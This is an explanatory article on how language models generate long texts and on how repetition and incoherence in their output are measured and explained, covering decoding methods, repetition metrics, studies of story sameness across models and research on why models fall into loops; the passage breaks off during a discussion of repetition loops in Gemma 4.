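# Can language models write long texts that hold together? How contradiction and repetition are measured, and what explains them

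## What makes a long text coherent, and how does a language model write one?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To write, the model predicts the next small unit of text, adds it, and repeats, thousands of times for a long answer. Critics have long held that this procedure can produce fluent sentences but not a coherent long text. They expect an essay to drift off its subject, or a character who died in chapter three to reappear alive in chapter nine. Whether they are right depends on what makes a text coherent and what the procedure can do.

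### Cohesion and coherence

Linguists use two similar words for two different things. Cohesion is the visible links between sentences: pronouns, connectives such as "therefore", words that recur. Coherence is the property of a text whose parts fit together in topic, facts, tone and reasoning. A passage can have plenty of the first and almost none of the second:

> Mara locked the boat shed at six. The shed stood on the north shore, where her brother had learned to swim. Swimming is therefore good for the lungs, and these organs were the reason the ferry left early. It was green. Because of that colour Mara, who never had a brother, went home and sold the shore.

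Every sentence is linked to the one before it. "The shed" recurs, "swimming" refers back to "swim", "these organs" to the lungs and "that colour" to green. The text also uses "therefore" and "because", although it contains no argument. *About Language* (2017), a Cambridge University Press workbook for teachers of English, has a similar example that moves from gravity to cotton to feeding ducks frozen peas. The workbook labels each pronoun and connective and calls the text "superficially cohesive".

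Good prose, by contrast, is often coherent without explicit connectives. In *Discourse Coherence*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a woman who takes a train from Paris to Istanbul and, in the next sentence, has a conference to attend. Readers infer that the conference is the reason for the trip without needing a "because". If the second sentence is instead about her liking spinach, the pronoun still links it to the first, but it no longer gives a reason for the trip. According to the chapter, explicit connectives mark only 47% of the relations between stretches of text in English and 22% in Chinese. Counting connectives therefore measures cohesion, but it is not a reliable measure of coherence.

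Coherence can also be local or global. A text is locally coherent when each sentence relates to its neighbours (as a reason, a contrast or a further detail, for example), the same people and things stay in focus, and the vocabulary belongs to one subject. Global coherence is the order of the whole, such as the plot of a story or the claim of an essay with its supporting premises. Two schemes that linguists use to annotate texts illustrate the difference. Rhetorical Structure Theory joins clauses pair by pair into a single tree that covers the whole text, while the Penn Discourse TreeBank labels only the relations between pairs of passages. A text could have a clear relation between every two neighbouring passages and still drift to an unrelated subject.

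A break in local coherence may help the text as a whole hold together. Ulbaek, in *Second Order Coherence*, argues that writers use local incoherence to divide a text into coherent chunks, and that readers can detect the divisions. A chapter that opens in another city with different characters marks such a division. *Citizen Kane*, which Jurafsky and Martin use as their opening example, begins with its hero's death and goes back through his life in flashbacks, yet it is coherent. Coherence also depends partly on the audience, and the Cambridge workbook accepts that one reader may find a text coherent when another does not.

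Over a long text, four things can hold or fail more or less separately:

- **Topic.** The passage about Mara starts with a shed and strays to lungs.
- **Facts about people and events.** Mara has a brother in the second sentence and never had one in the last. This is a self-contradiction: two statements in one text that cannot both be true in the world the text describes.
- **Tone.** The remark about swimming comes from a health leaflet, in the middle of a story.
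- **Logical structure.** Nothing about lungs gives a ferry a reason to leave early.

Repetition and contradiction are not always faults. A contract may repeat "the Lessee" two hundred times because a synonym could be read as referring to a second party, and ballads and sermons use refrains deliberately. Statements can also contradict each other while the world of the text stays consistent. If a witness in a novel swears she spent the night in Lisbon and a hotel register later shows she was in Porto, the reader learns that she lied. An unreliable narrator can likewise contradict himself throughout a book. Facts can also change over time, so Mara may lock the shed at six and leave it open at seven. Any automatic count of repeated phrases or clashing sentences will include some of these harmless cases, and someone has to decide how to treat them.

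### Writing one token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rare name may take three or four. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the model assigns a probability to the whole by multiplying the probability of each token given all those before it:

P(x₁…xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n

The vertical bar means "given". This identity, the chain rule of probability, holds for every probability distribution over texts, including one that gives probability only to Tolstoy's finished novels. Writing from left to right therefore does not by itself rule out any coherent text. If every factor were exactly right, a model would produce whole books in the same proportions as its source. The difficulty is getting the factors right. To give the right probabilities for the first page of a detective story,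 for example, a model has to account for the ways detective stories end.

A language model generates text by applying the formula one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the loop in *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook. From the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. The model therefore conditions on its own output as well as on the user's request, and nothing marks the parts it wrote as doubtful. It cannot change a token after it has been added. If an unlucky pick gives Mara a brother on page two, the model conditions on that brother when it writes page three.

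A language model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Text outside the window has no influence on the next token unless other software brings it back in as a summary or a quotation. By the mid-2020s, windows ranged from hundreds of thousands of tokens to millions. A novel of 100,000 English words is roughly 130,000 tokens, so for most long texts, everything written so far fits in the window.

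### Picking the token

The decoding method is the rule that picks the next token from the model's probabilities. It is separate from the model, and a user can often change it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the choice with the words "So long and thanks for" and four candidates for the next token. The first column of figures below is theirs, and the others are calculated from it.

| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus, 0.9 |
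|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.75 | 1.35 | 1.93 | 1.47 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and so how uncertain the model is. The formula is H = −∑ p log₂ p, summed over the candidates. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With four candidates, its maximum is 2 bits, which occurs when each has a probability of one quarter.

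Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". It takes no more computation than a random draw and avoids improbable sequences, so Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes recommend it as a default to try. But choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest total probability. In the textbook's example, "the" follows "all" with probability 0.77, so "all the" scores 0.44 × 0.77 = 0.34, and nothing that begins with "the" can beat that, because "the" starts at 0.33. Suppose instead that the best continuation of "all" had a probability of only 0.5, for a total of 0.22, and that some continuation of "the" had 0.8, for a total of 0.26. Greedy decoding would still choose "all", but a beam search with two partial texts would find the more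 probable pair.

Manning's *Text generation strategies and prompting techniques* classifies both methods as deterministic, meaning that the same prompt and model yield the same text. The alternative is to draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Temperature sets how random the draw is. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, "all" becomes more likely at the expense of the other candidates. At T = 2, the probabilities of the four candidates move closer together, and "that" turns up almost twice as often as before.

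Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, cuts off the tail of the distribution. It keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and samples only from that set. With a threshold of 0.9, the set is "all", "the" and "your", which together have a probability of 0.92. Dropping one candidate of four makes little difference, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Thousands of absurd tokens, each with a tiny probability, can add up to a real chance of an absurd word somewhere in a long text.

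The same model can write quite different prose under different decoding rules. When an experiment finds that a model repeats itself or loses coherence, that finding is about the model and the decoding rule together.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The kind of model matters just as much. A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Given the line "Write a story about a lighthouse", it may well continue with more writing prompts, because such lines often appear in lists. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, and it will normally write the story.

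A reasoning model gets a further kind of training, which teaches it to write out long working before it answers. The working consists of ordinary tokens, produced by the same loop. When writing a long text, the model can put an outline or a list of characters into its context window before the first sentence of the story, and can notice there that the brother makes no sense. Much of the older research on repetition and incoherence used base models, some of it with greedy decoding, so its numbers may not apply to a reasoning model of 2026.

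### Where the doubt came from

The idea that prediction gives only local fluency predates computers that could test it, and it was correct for the first models of text. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted how often vowels and consonants follow one another in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, and showed that the chance of a vowel depends on the letter before. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same method in 1948 to generate imitation English, with each letter depending on the one or two before it, or each word on the word before. Shannon knew that the approximation was crude, as a textbook draft by Digital-AI-Finance points out. He wanted to describe the statistical properties of a source of messages, not to explain how people choose their words.

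The descendants of these models are n-gram models; an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A trigram model, where n is 3, replaces the full history in the chain rule with the last two words:

P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁) ≈ P(wₙ | wₙ₋₂ wₙ₋₁)

A trigram model estimates the probability of a third word after a given pair by dividing the number of times the three occur together in a collection of texts by the number of times the pair occurs. Suppose the text of a play so far reads "Enter Ilse. Good evening," and the next word should be her name. The name is three words back, but the model uses only the last two words, "Good evening," so it assigns exactly the same probabilities as it would if Omar had come in. No amount of training text fixes this, because the name is not in the model's input.

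Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, quote a sentence generated by a trigram model of Jane Austen's novels that contains the words "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Any three consecutive words of that phrase could be plausible English, but the whole does not hold together, which is also the problem with the story of Mara and the shed.

Using longer n-grams is difficult because most long word sequences never appear in the text being counted. One example in the textbook is a collection of 9,332 questions that people asked a restaurant guide, with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. That vocabulary allows about two million pairs and three billion triples. Even in a small table of eight words chosen because they go together, most of the pairs never occur. The whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences, since people keep writing new ones.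 A later project, infini-gram, made it possible to look up n-grams of any length in 5 trillion tokens of text. This solves the storage problem, but the first thousand words of a new story will still have no match.

In 1956 Noam Chomsky added an objection that applies however much text is available. English grammar lets a writer put a clause of any length between a subject and its verb, so a model with a fixed number of states, such as an n-gram model, cannot get agreement right in every case. Keeping a plot consistent requires remembering far more than the two or three words such a model uses.

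Today's models are still statistical. They learn from text, and their output is a probability distribution. Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they generate text by sampling possible next words, just as n-gram models do. An n-gram model gets its probabilities by looking up counts, whereas a large language model computes them with a network trained to predict the next word. The network can produce probabilities even for a context that has never occurred before, which overcomes the shortage of counts and makes a window of a million tokens useful.

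A model with a finite window is still a Markov process, so Chomsky's point applies to it in principle. But its memory is a million tokens, where Shannon's model had one word, and most books are shorter than that. Ilse's name can be 50,000 tokens back and still be part of the input, which makes it possible for the name to affect the next word but doesn't guarantee that it will. The modern form of the old doubt is that distant text has little effect even when it is available. According to this explanation, called shallow contextual modelling, models predict mostly from nearby words and surface patterns, without tracking what the whole text has established. Testing this requires experiments, whereas the case against the trigram could be settled by looking at its formula.

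## How is repetition measured, and what do the measures find in current prose?

Repetition is the easiest fault of a long text to count, because a program can find a repeated phrase without understanding it. The word covers both repetition within one text, such as a novel that uses the same phrase on every page, and sameness across texts, such as when a model writes nearly the same novel for two people. Each of those two novels may have hardly a repeated phrase, and someone who reads only one will not notice the sameness. Only repetition within a text bears directly on whether the text holds together, but much of the research on recent models measures sameness across texts.

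### Counting repeated phrases

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured repetition within a text as the share of its n-grams that duplicate an earlier one. This is the repetition rate, or seq-rep-n:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams ÷ number of all n-grams)

The usual choice is n = 4. Take the sentence "we are going to crash ." with the full stop as a token of its own, which makes six tokens. Written twice, it has 12 tokens and 9 four-grams, since a four-gram can start at any token except the last three. The four-grams that start at tokens 7, 8 and 9 duplicate those that start at 1, 2 and 3. That leaves 6 distinct ones and a score of 1 − 6/9 = 0.33. Every further copy adds six four-grams and nothing new:

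| Copies of the sentence | Tokens | Four-grams | Distinct four-grams | seq-rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 60 | 57 | 6 | 0.89 |

In a similar real case, one of the models that Welleck and colleagues tested continued a passage about a failing aircraft with "We're going to crash" over and over, and scored 0.787. With greedy decoding, the model's continuations averaged 0.44. The human text, from Wikipedia, averaged 0.006, which is less than one repeated four-gram in a passage of 100 tokens.

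Distinct-n is the same count without the subtraction, so three copies of the sentence have a distinct-4 of 0.40. With n = 1, it is the type-token ratio, an old measure of vocabulary richness. Researchers also compute distinct-n on many texts joined end to end, which mixes repetition within texts with similarity between them.

Loops are a more extreme form of repetition, so they suit a stricter criterion, which requires some 30-gram to occur at least 20 times in the text. The crash sentence meets it only after 24 copies, because each 30-gram spans five of them. A paragraph that appears ten times would not count as a loop. The criterion also fails to detect loops that contain a counter. Welleck and colleagues print an output of the early model GPT-2 that describes each successive pair of a crustacean's legs as armed with "a large, asymmetrical, and long-range laser cannon". Each sentence is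 shorter than 30 tokens and has a new number (second, third, fourth), so no 30-gram recurs. Seq-rep-4 detects this kind of loop better, because about three quarters of the four-grams in each new sentence are duplicates.

More variation also lowers seq-rep-4. In another output from the same paper, a basketball player "was named to" one team after another, each time on a new date. The output scores only 0.277, although most readers would say the text is stuck. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) uses a similar trigram score, intended to catch obvious loops rather than subtle repetition of style.

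### Compression and overlap between texts

Compression can detect repeats of any length. A program such as gzip replaces a string that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares nine scores on summaries of news articles, recommends this ratio because it is quick to compute and correlates with most of the slower phrase counts. However, gzip searches back only 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,500 English words, so it cannot match a phrase in the last chapter of a novel with one in the first. Papers also differ on whether a high or low ratio indicates repetition. In *SPA* (2026), a paper on rewriting texts as training data, a lower value means more redundancy.

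Self-BLEU measures how much wording the texts in a set share. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many n-grams a translation shares with a reference translation. Self-BLEU treats each text in turn as the translation and the others as its references, then averages the results. Because it only compares texts with each other, it can't measure repetition within a single text. Pairwise scores are also slow to compute. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates running times of 48 to 800 hours for a set of about 50,000 instructions.

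### Length, and what counts as normal

Most of these scores get worse as a text gets longer, whoever wrote it. Names and stock phrases recur and new words appear more slowly, even when the writer is no less inventive. The full news articles in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* average 452 words and have a compression ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for their first three sentences alone.

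Length can also change the ranking of models. Among six models that summarised the news articles, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest compression ratio. When the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest, Llama-2 scored as the most repetitive instead. Cutting makes scores comparable but removes the end of a text, where any looping would appear. A moving window avoids this by averaging the type-token ratio over stretches of fixed length, but it counts only single words, and only when they recur within one window.

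Even at a fixed length, a lower repetition score is not always better. A model that Welleck and colleagues had trained to avoid repeats reached a seq-rep-4 of 0.0003 with nucleus sampling, a twentieth of the human rate. Its continuations used 34,700 different tokens, compared with 19,800 in the human ones, and the researchers took this as a sign that such settings may be too random. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) used 1 minus seq-rep-4 as a reward in training. This reward is highest for a text that never repeats a four-word sequence, although most contracts and nearly all songs do. *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (2025) more sensibly ranks models by how close their scores are to that of the human stories.

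A human reference text has to match the model's text in genre as well as in length, because some human prose is very repetitive. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) gives counts for Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, a short prose work whose second half uses only words from the first. Those counts work out to a seq-rep-4 of 0.58.

### Repetition in other words

"Mara locked the boat shed at six" and "At six o'clock she turned the key in the boathouse door" report the same event but share no four-gram. A story can report this event three times, worded differently each time, and still have a seq-rep-4 of zero.

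Researchers usually detect repeated meaning with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can compare every pair of sentences in a text and flag the pairs whose similarity is above some threshold. But sentences on the same subject also get similar lists, even when each adds something new. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two generated stories about a government secret. Embeddings matched two passages because both mention chaos, panic and rebellion, although the threat of chaos is the reason for the secret in one story and the consequence of revealing it in the other.

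Texts can also repeat grammatical patterns, even when the words differ. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences of four to eight tags that recur across a collection. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one of the collection's common sequences. In summaries of film reviews, six-tag templates appeared in 95% of model outputs on average and in 38% of human texts. Changing the temperature or nucleus threshold barely affected the rate for OLMo, an open model whose training data are public. About three quarters of OLMo's templates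 were already common in those data.

The rate also depends on genre. For summaries of medical evidence, it was 88% for models and 83% for people, because these summaries follow a formula whoever writes them. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, but part-of-speech tags are still in use. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) lists repetition and templated writing as separate faults, and measures repetition by the compression ratio of both the words and their tags.

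Plots can repeat without any shared wording or grammar. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man who is late for a train asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The policeman did nothing like this in any of the 100 continuations GPT-4 wrote. He told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and a bakery was a landmark in 16.

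To put a number on such echoes, Xu and colleagues cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. From each point before a given segment, a model writes 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then acts as a model judge (a language model that grades texts or finds errors in them) and decides whether the event in the segment also happens in each continuation. If pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from point j that contain the event of segment i, the score of the segment is a weighted average of −log pᵢⱼ:

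SGᵢ = −∑ λʲ log pᵢⱼ ÷ ∑ λʲ, with j running from 1 to i − 1 and λ = 0.9

Rare events get high scores. Because λ is below 1, early points weigh more, so a segment's score falls most when the model already produces its event from the opening lines. In one human story, everybody in a block of flats finds a note reading "DUCK!" under the door. The segment in which the crowd wonders what is going on scores 3.00, while the one in which a woman comes out of the last flat with a note reading "Goose" scores 13.82.

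The same paper tests how well other measures detect a shared plot event. Four people judged 20 pairs of plot segments, and the researchers computed the rank correlation of each measure with the average human answer:

| Measure | Correlation with human judgment |
|---|---|
| Compression ratio | 0.07 |
| N-gram diversity | 0.23 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.33 |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 0.46 |
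| Sentence embeddings | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.85 |

Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the ranking makes sense, with the measures that count exact phrases at the bottom. The judge is expensive, since a 500-word story takes 910 model calls, which cost about $7 at 2025 prices. The number of calls grows with the square of the number of segments, so judging a whole novel would cost too much for most researchers.

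On 100 stories and television plot summaries, the human texts scored well above those of GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. The comparison favours the humans because it measures every text against what a model would have written, and a model's own stories are naturally typical of that model. Xu and colleagues partly address this bias by scoring LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations. The scores rose by only 0.6 on the plot summaries and 1.6 on the stories, while the gap to the human texts was more than 6. The two models therefore share many of their plots. It is still unknown how often a hundred people would repeat one another if they continued Kafka's opening.

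Namuduri and colleagues compare texts by the questions they answer, which linguists call questions under discussion. For example, a passage about why officials kept a secret answers "Why was the truth hidden?", whatever the secret is. GPT-4o divides a text into segments, strips out names and details, writes one or two questions for each segment, and looks for sentences in the other text that answer them. Two segments match if each answers the other's questions. In one test, two prompts asked for a story in which the head of NASA explains to the new president that the Earth is flat or, in the second prompt, that it is the centre of the solar system. Gemini 1.5 Flash responded to both with the same sequence of briefing, justification and burden of responsibility. A human writer responded to the flat-Earth prompt with a set of memories.

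The measure agreed with human annotators only moderately. Its F1 score, which balances missed matches against false ones and has a maximum of 1, was 0.38, compared with 0.36 for a direct judgment by GPT-4o-mini and 0.29 for embeddings. People also find the task hard. When two linguistics students picked out the segments that answer a question, their choices overlapped by 56%. The finding that models reuse structures more than people do is based on only ten human texts, which were on average more than twice as long as the 90 generated ones.

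### Repetition within one long text

Massaro compares *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir of about 31,000 tokens by ChatGPT, with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, a classic American memoir. In the ChatGPT book, 75.6% of four-grams are distinct, compared with 98.9% in the Adams excerpt, so seq-rep-4 is about 0.24 for ChatGPT and 0.01 for Adams. ChatGPT wrote "as an AI" 110 times, usually at the start of a sentence, and "despite these challenges" 16 times. The most frequent three-word phrase in the Adams excerpt, "he could not", occurs 22 times.

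The difference is large, but it is weak evidence about models of 2026. The book came out in 2022, and Forrest Xiao prompted ChatGPT and assembled the text. ChatGPT's context window at the time held a few thousand tokens, so most of the book cannot have been in it when the model wrote the later chapters. A person who had to write a memoir without rereading it might also overuse a phrase. Adams is a demanding comparison too, since few memoirs are so varied.

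Massaro also compares two larger collections of 8 million tokens each, one written by various models and the other by people. In the generated collection, 69% of the four-grams are distinct, compared with 89% in the human one. "One of the most" appears 2,787 times in the generated collection and 870 times in the human one. But these counts pool many texts, and several models answered the same prompts, so part of the repetition is between texts rather than within them.

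*Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (2025) measures how the amount of new information per token varies within single documents. The researchers compared human texts, including BBC news articles, with continuations that models wrote from the same openings. In both English and Chinese, the amount rose and fell more regularly in the generated texts. Repeated phrases can produce this pattern, especially over short distances, but the researchers think repetition explains only part of it. None of these comparisons shows how often a current model repeats itself in a novel-length text.

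### Sameness across texts

The evidence on recent models is much better for sameness across texts. Such sameness does not show that the models lose track of what they have written, since even a thoroughly predictable story can be coherent.

Some of the sameness is in the wording. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mainly studies the few names that models give their characters, but it also reports on stock phrases. The most common mid-story pivot phrase in Spanish appeared in stories from all 20 models, and the most common one in French appeared in stories from 19. Reviewers checked the 80 most frequent candidates for formulaic openings in English and Spanish and confirmed 94% of them. The rest were genre conventions, such as "once upon a time".

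*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) includes stories by several people writing from the same prompt, which *Echoes in AI* lacks. The 44 prompts and the human stories, which are 200 to 300 words long, come from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote two stories per prompt. Each comparison uses a reference story and two candidates, and the candidate with the more similar narrative is chosen. When one candidate comes from the same source as the reference, it should be chosen half the time if stories from all sources are equally alike.

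For most of the models, the candidate from the same model won 80 to 90% of the time. When the reference was written by a person, the other human story won only 30.8% of the time, so a model's story was usually closer to a person's story than a second person's was. The researchers interpret this to mean that models write something like the average of what people write. Individual human stories differ from that average in different ways, so they are further from one another than from the average.

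A program made these judgments, using GPT-5 to break each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and embeddings to compare the results. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time. Higher temperatures and instructions about what to avoid did little to make the stories more varied. However, a 250-word story leaves little room to depart from the obvious plot.

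Longer texts show a similar pattern. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models each continued the same novel openings five times, and the continuations had very similar plots. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison and starts from 10,272 published short stories by human authors. Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred a prompt that could have led to each story, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote stories from these prompts. The stories average 4,753 words. Gemini 3 Flash, itself one of the five models, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time and how openly it states its moral.

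Using only the answers about narrative, not style, a classifier could tell human from generated stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. The generated stories explained their themes too much and had tidy, single-threaded plots. The human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. This shows that the two groups differ, but not that either group is repetitive, since a classifier can separate crime novels from romances however varied each group is.

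A more relevant measure is the rarity score of Russell and colleagues, which ranks each story by how unusual its combination of narrative choices is. Human stories averaged the 71st percentile and generated ones the 49th, and the five models formed a tight cluster. Part of that gap may arise because models wrote five of every six stories in the collection, so any choice that all five make is automatically common. The human writers also had an advantage in variety because they thought up their own stories, while the models worked from prompts that another model had written.

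## Why do models fall into loops?

A model in a loop writes the same passage again and again until it reaches its length limit, whereas a novel that overuses a phrase still moves forward. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019, write 5,000 passages. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of them got stuck in repetition. With nucleus sampling the figure was 0.36%, close to the 0.28% for human text.

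The network was the same in both cases, so it gave some probability to continuations that would have ended the loop, but greedy decoding never chose them. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that people don't write the most probable text. The probabilities a model gives to the words in a human passage go up and down, since a writer who always chose the expected word would tell the reader very little. In greedily decoded text, the probabilities stay high throughout. That may explain why the prose is dull, but not why the most probable next sentence is so often a repeat of the previous one.

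### The training objective

Welleck and colleagues found that their model repeated more than 40% of its four-grams under greedy decoding, and they attributed this to how models are trained. Standard training minimises −log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where xₜ is the next token of a human text and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. This loss depends only on the probability of the right token. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.3, the loss is the same whether the other 0.7 is spread over a thousand sensible alternatives or placed on a repeat of the last word. Standard training also uses only human text, so it never corrects loops that the model generates.

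Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for probable repeats:

Lₜ = −log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) − α ∑ log(1 − p(c | x₍<ₜ₎)), summed over all c in Cₜ

Cₜ is the set of tokens that have already occurred in the text, excluding xₜ in case the human writer repeated a word. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. If the model gives an old token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.1 = 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, it is 0.11. A second version of the method lets the model write a continuation and then penalises each token that belongs to a repeated n-gram. Using both versions together reduced the share of repeated four-grams under greedy decoding to about 6%.

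Training with a penalty on repeats can remove most of the repetition. This doesn't prove that the standard objective caused it, because the penalty should reduce repeats whatever their cause. Later instruction-tuned models often looped far less, though they were trained with much the same objective.

### Repetition that feeds itself

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Jin Xu et al., 2022) studied what keeps a loop going by repeating a sentence in a model's context and measuring the probability of each token in the next copy. These probabilities rose with the number of copies, even when the "sentence" was a string of random tokens, and they rose most for sentences that were probable to begin with.

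A small increase in the probability of repeating each token makes a model much more likely to repeat a whole sentence. If a sentence has ten tokens and the model repeats each with a probability of 0.9, it repeats the whole sentence 35% of the time. At 0.99, it does so 90% of the time. At 0.999, it does so 99% of the time, so even random sampling rarely breaks the loop.

Continuing a loop is partly correct prediction. A document that has repeated the same line twenty times is probably a song, a log file or a broken web page, and the line is likely to appear again, so even a perfect model of web text would continue the loop. It is harder to explain how a model gets from ordinary prose to the second and third copy of a line, and self-reinforcement explains little of that.

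### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause of loops in the training data. They sorted five datasets by how repetitive the text was and trained GPT-2 models on the different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. Since repetitive documents may also be unusual in other ways, the researchers then randomly blocked the model's access to repeated words during training, and these models repeated themselves less. In their view, unlikelihood training and remedies for self-reinforcement both work because they penalise the repeats in the training data.

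This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But it doesn't show that the data are the only cause, and Li and colleagues noted that nobody had measured how much a model's size and architecture contribute.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared how often 17 published models get stuck repeating a single token. The procedure starts with two random tokens, adds the most probable next token given only those two, then repeats this with the latest two tokens. Out of 96 starts, 43% ended in a single token repeated forever for Pythia-160M, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text. The two model families also differed at larger sizes. Most of the models in both families tended to produce a line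 break, but the GPT-Neo models then went on to other tokens.

Something besides the training text and the number of parameters must therefore matter, but the comparison can't show what, because the two families also differ in their tokenizers and training schedules, among other things. This procedure is also very different from writing a page of prose. When the window grew from 2 tokens to 16, the share fell to zero in four of the six models Vera Zúñiga tested.

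The census in the same paper gives little support to an older theory about training data. Fu and colleagues argued in 2021 that loops form at "high-inflow" words, which many other words lead to. The end point had very high inflow in 12 of the 13 models, but common words nearly always do. Compared with the 50 words closest to it in frequency, the end point had unusually high inflow in only one model.

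### Copying circuits

Most current language models contain attention heads, components that pick out some earlier tokens and pass on information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a type that copies, called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has introduced Ilse Brandt and the model has just written "Ilse" again, the head makes "Brandt" more likely.

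The circuit that helps keep a surname constant can also sustain a loop. Once the model starts repeating a sentence, every token has an earlier copy, and the head promotes the token that followed that copy. A model in a loop is therefore still using the earlier text, though in the wrong way, so loops are poor evidence for shallow contextual modelling in its simplest form.

The explanations based on circuits and training data can both be right, since the circuits develop during training. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed.

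Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether the same mechanism causes every loop. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences and let them continue with greedy decoding. In 82% of cases the model began to repeat itself (two copies were enough to count). For each prompt that led to repetition, the researchers made a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated phrase. Both prompts produced exactly the same repeated output, but the two cases looked different inside the network.

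After natural text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the repeated phrase a high probability from the first cycle. After the bare copies, the probability started low and rose steeply. The researchers also measured how strongly each attention head favoured the token that continues the cycle over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads were active in both cases, but they peaked later after natural text, at about the point where the context contained two copies. A third head contributed only after natural text and a fourth only after the bare copies. Some heads also worked against the repetition after the bare copies, but none did so to a significant degree after natural text.

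The difference in probability is partly a result of the design. Mahaut and Franzon selected the natural prompts because greedy decoding produces the phrase from them, so a high initial probability is expected. The difference between the heads suggests that a loop can start without much copying, and that the copying heads take over once there is something to copy.

If loops depended on a single circuit, removing it should stop them. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. These models often loop when writing long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 entries right and then wrote "Volans" for each of the other 41.

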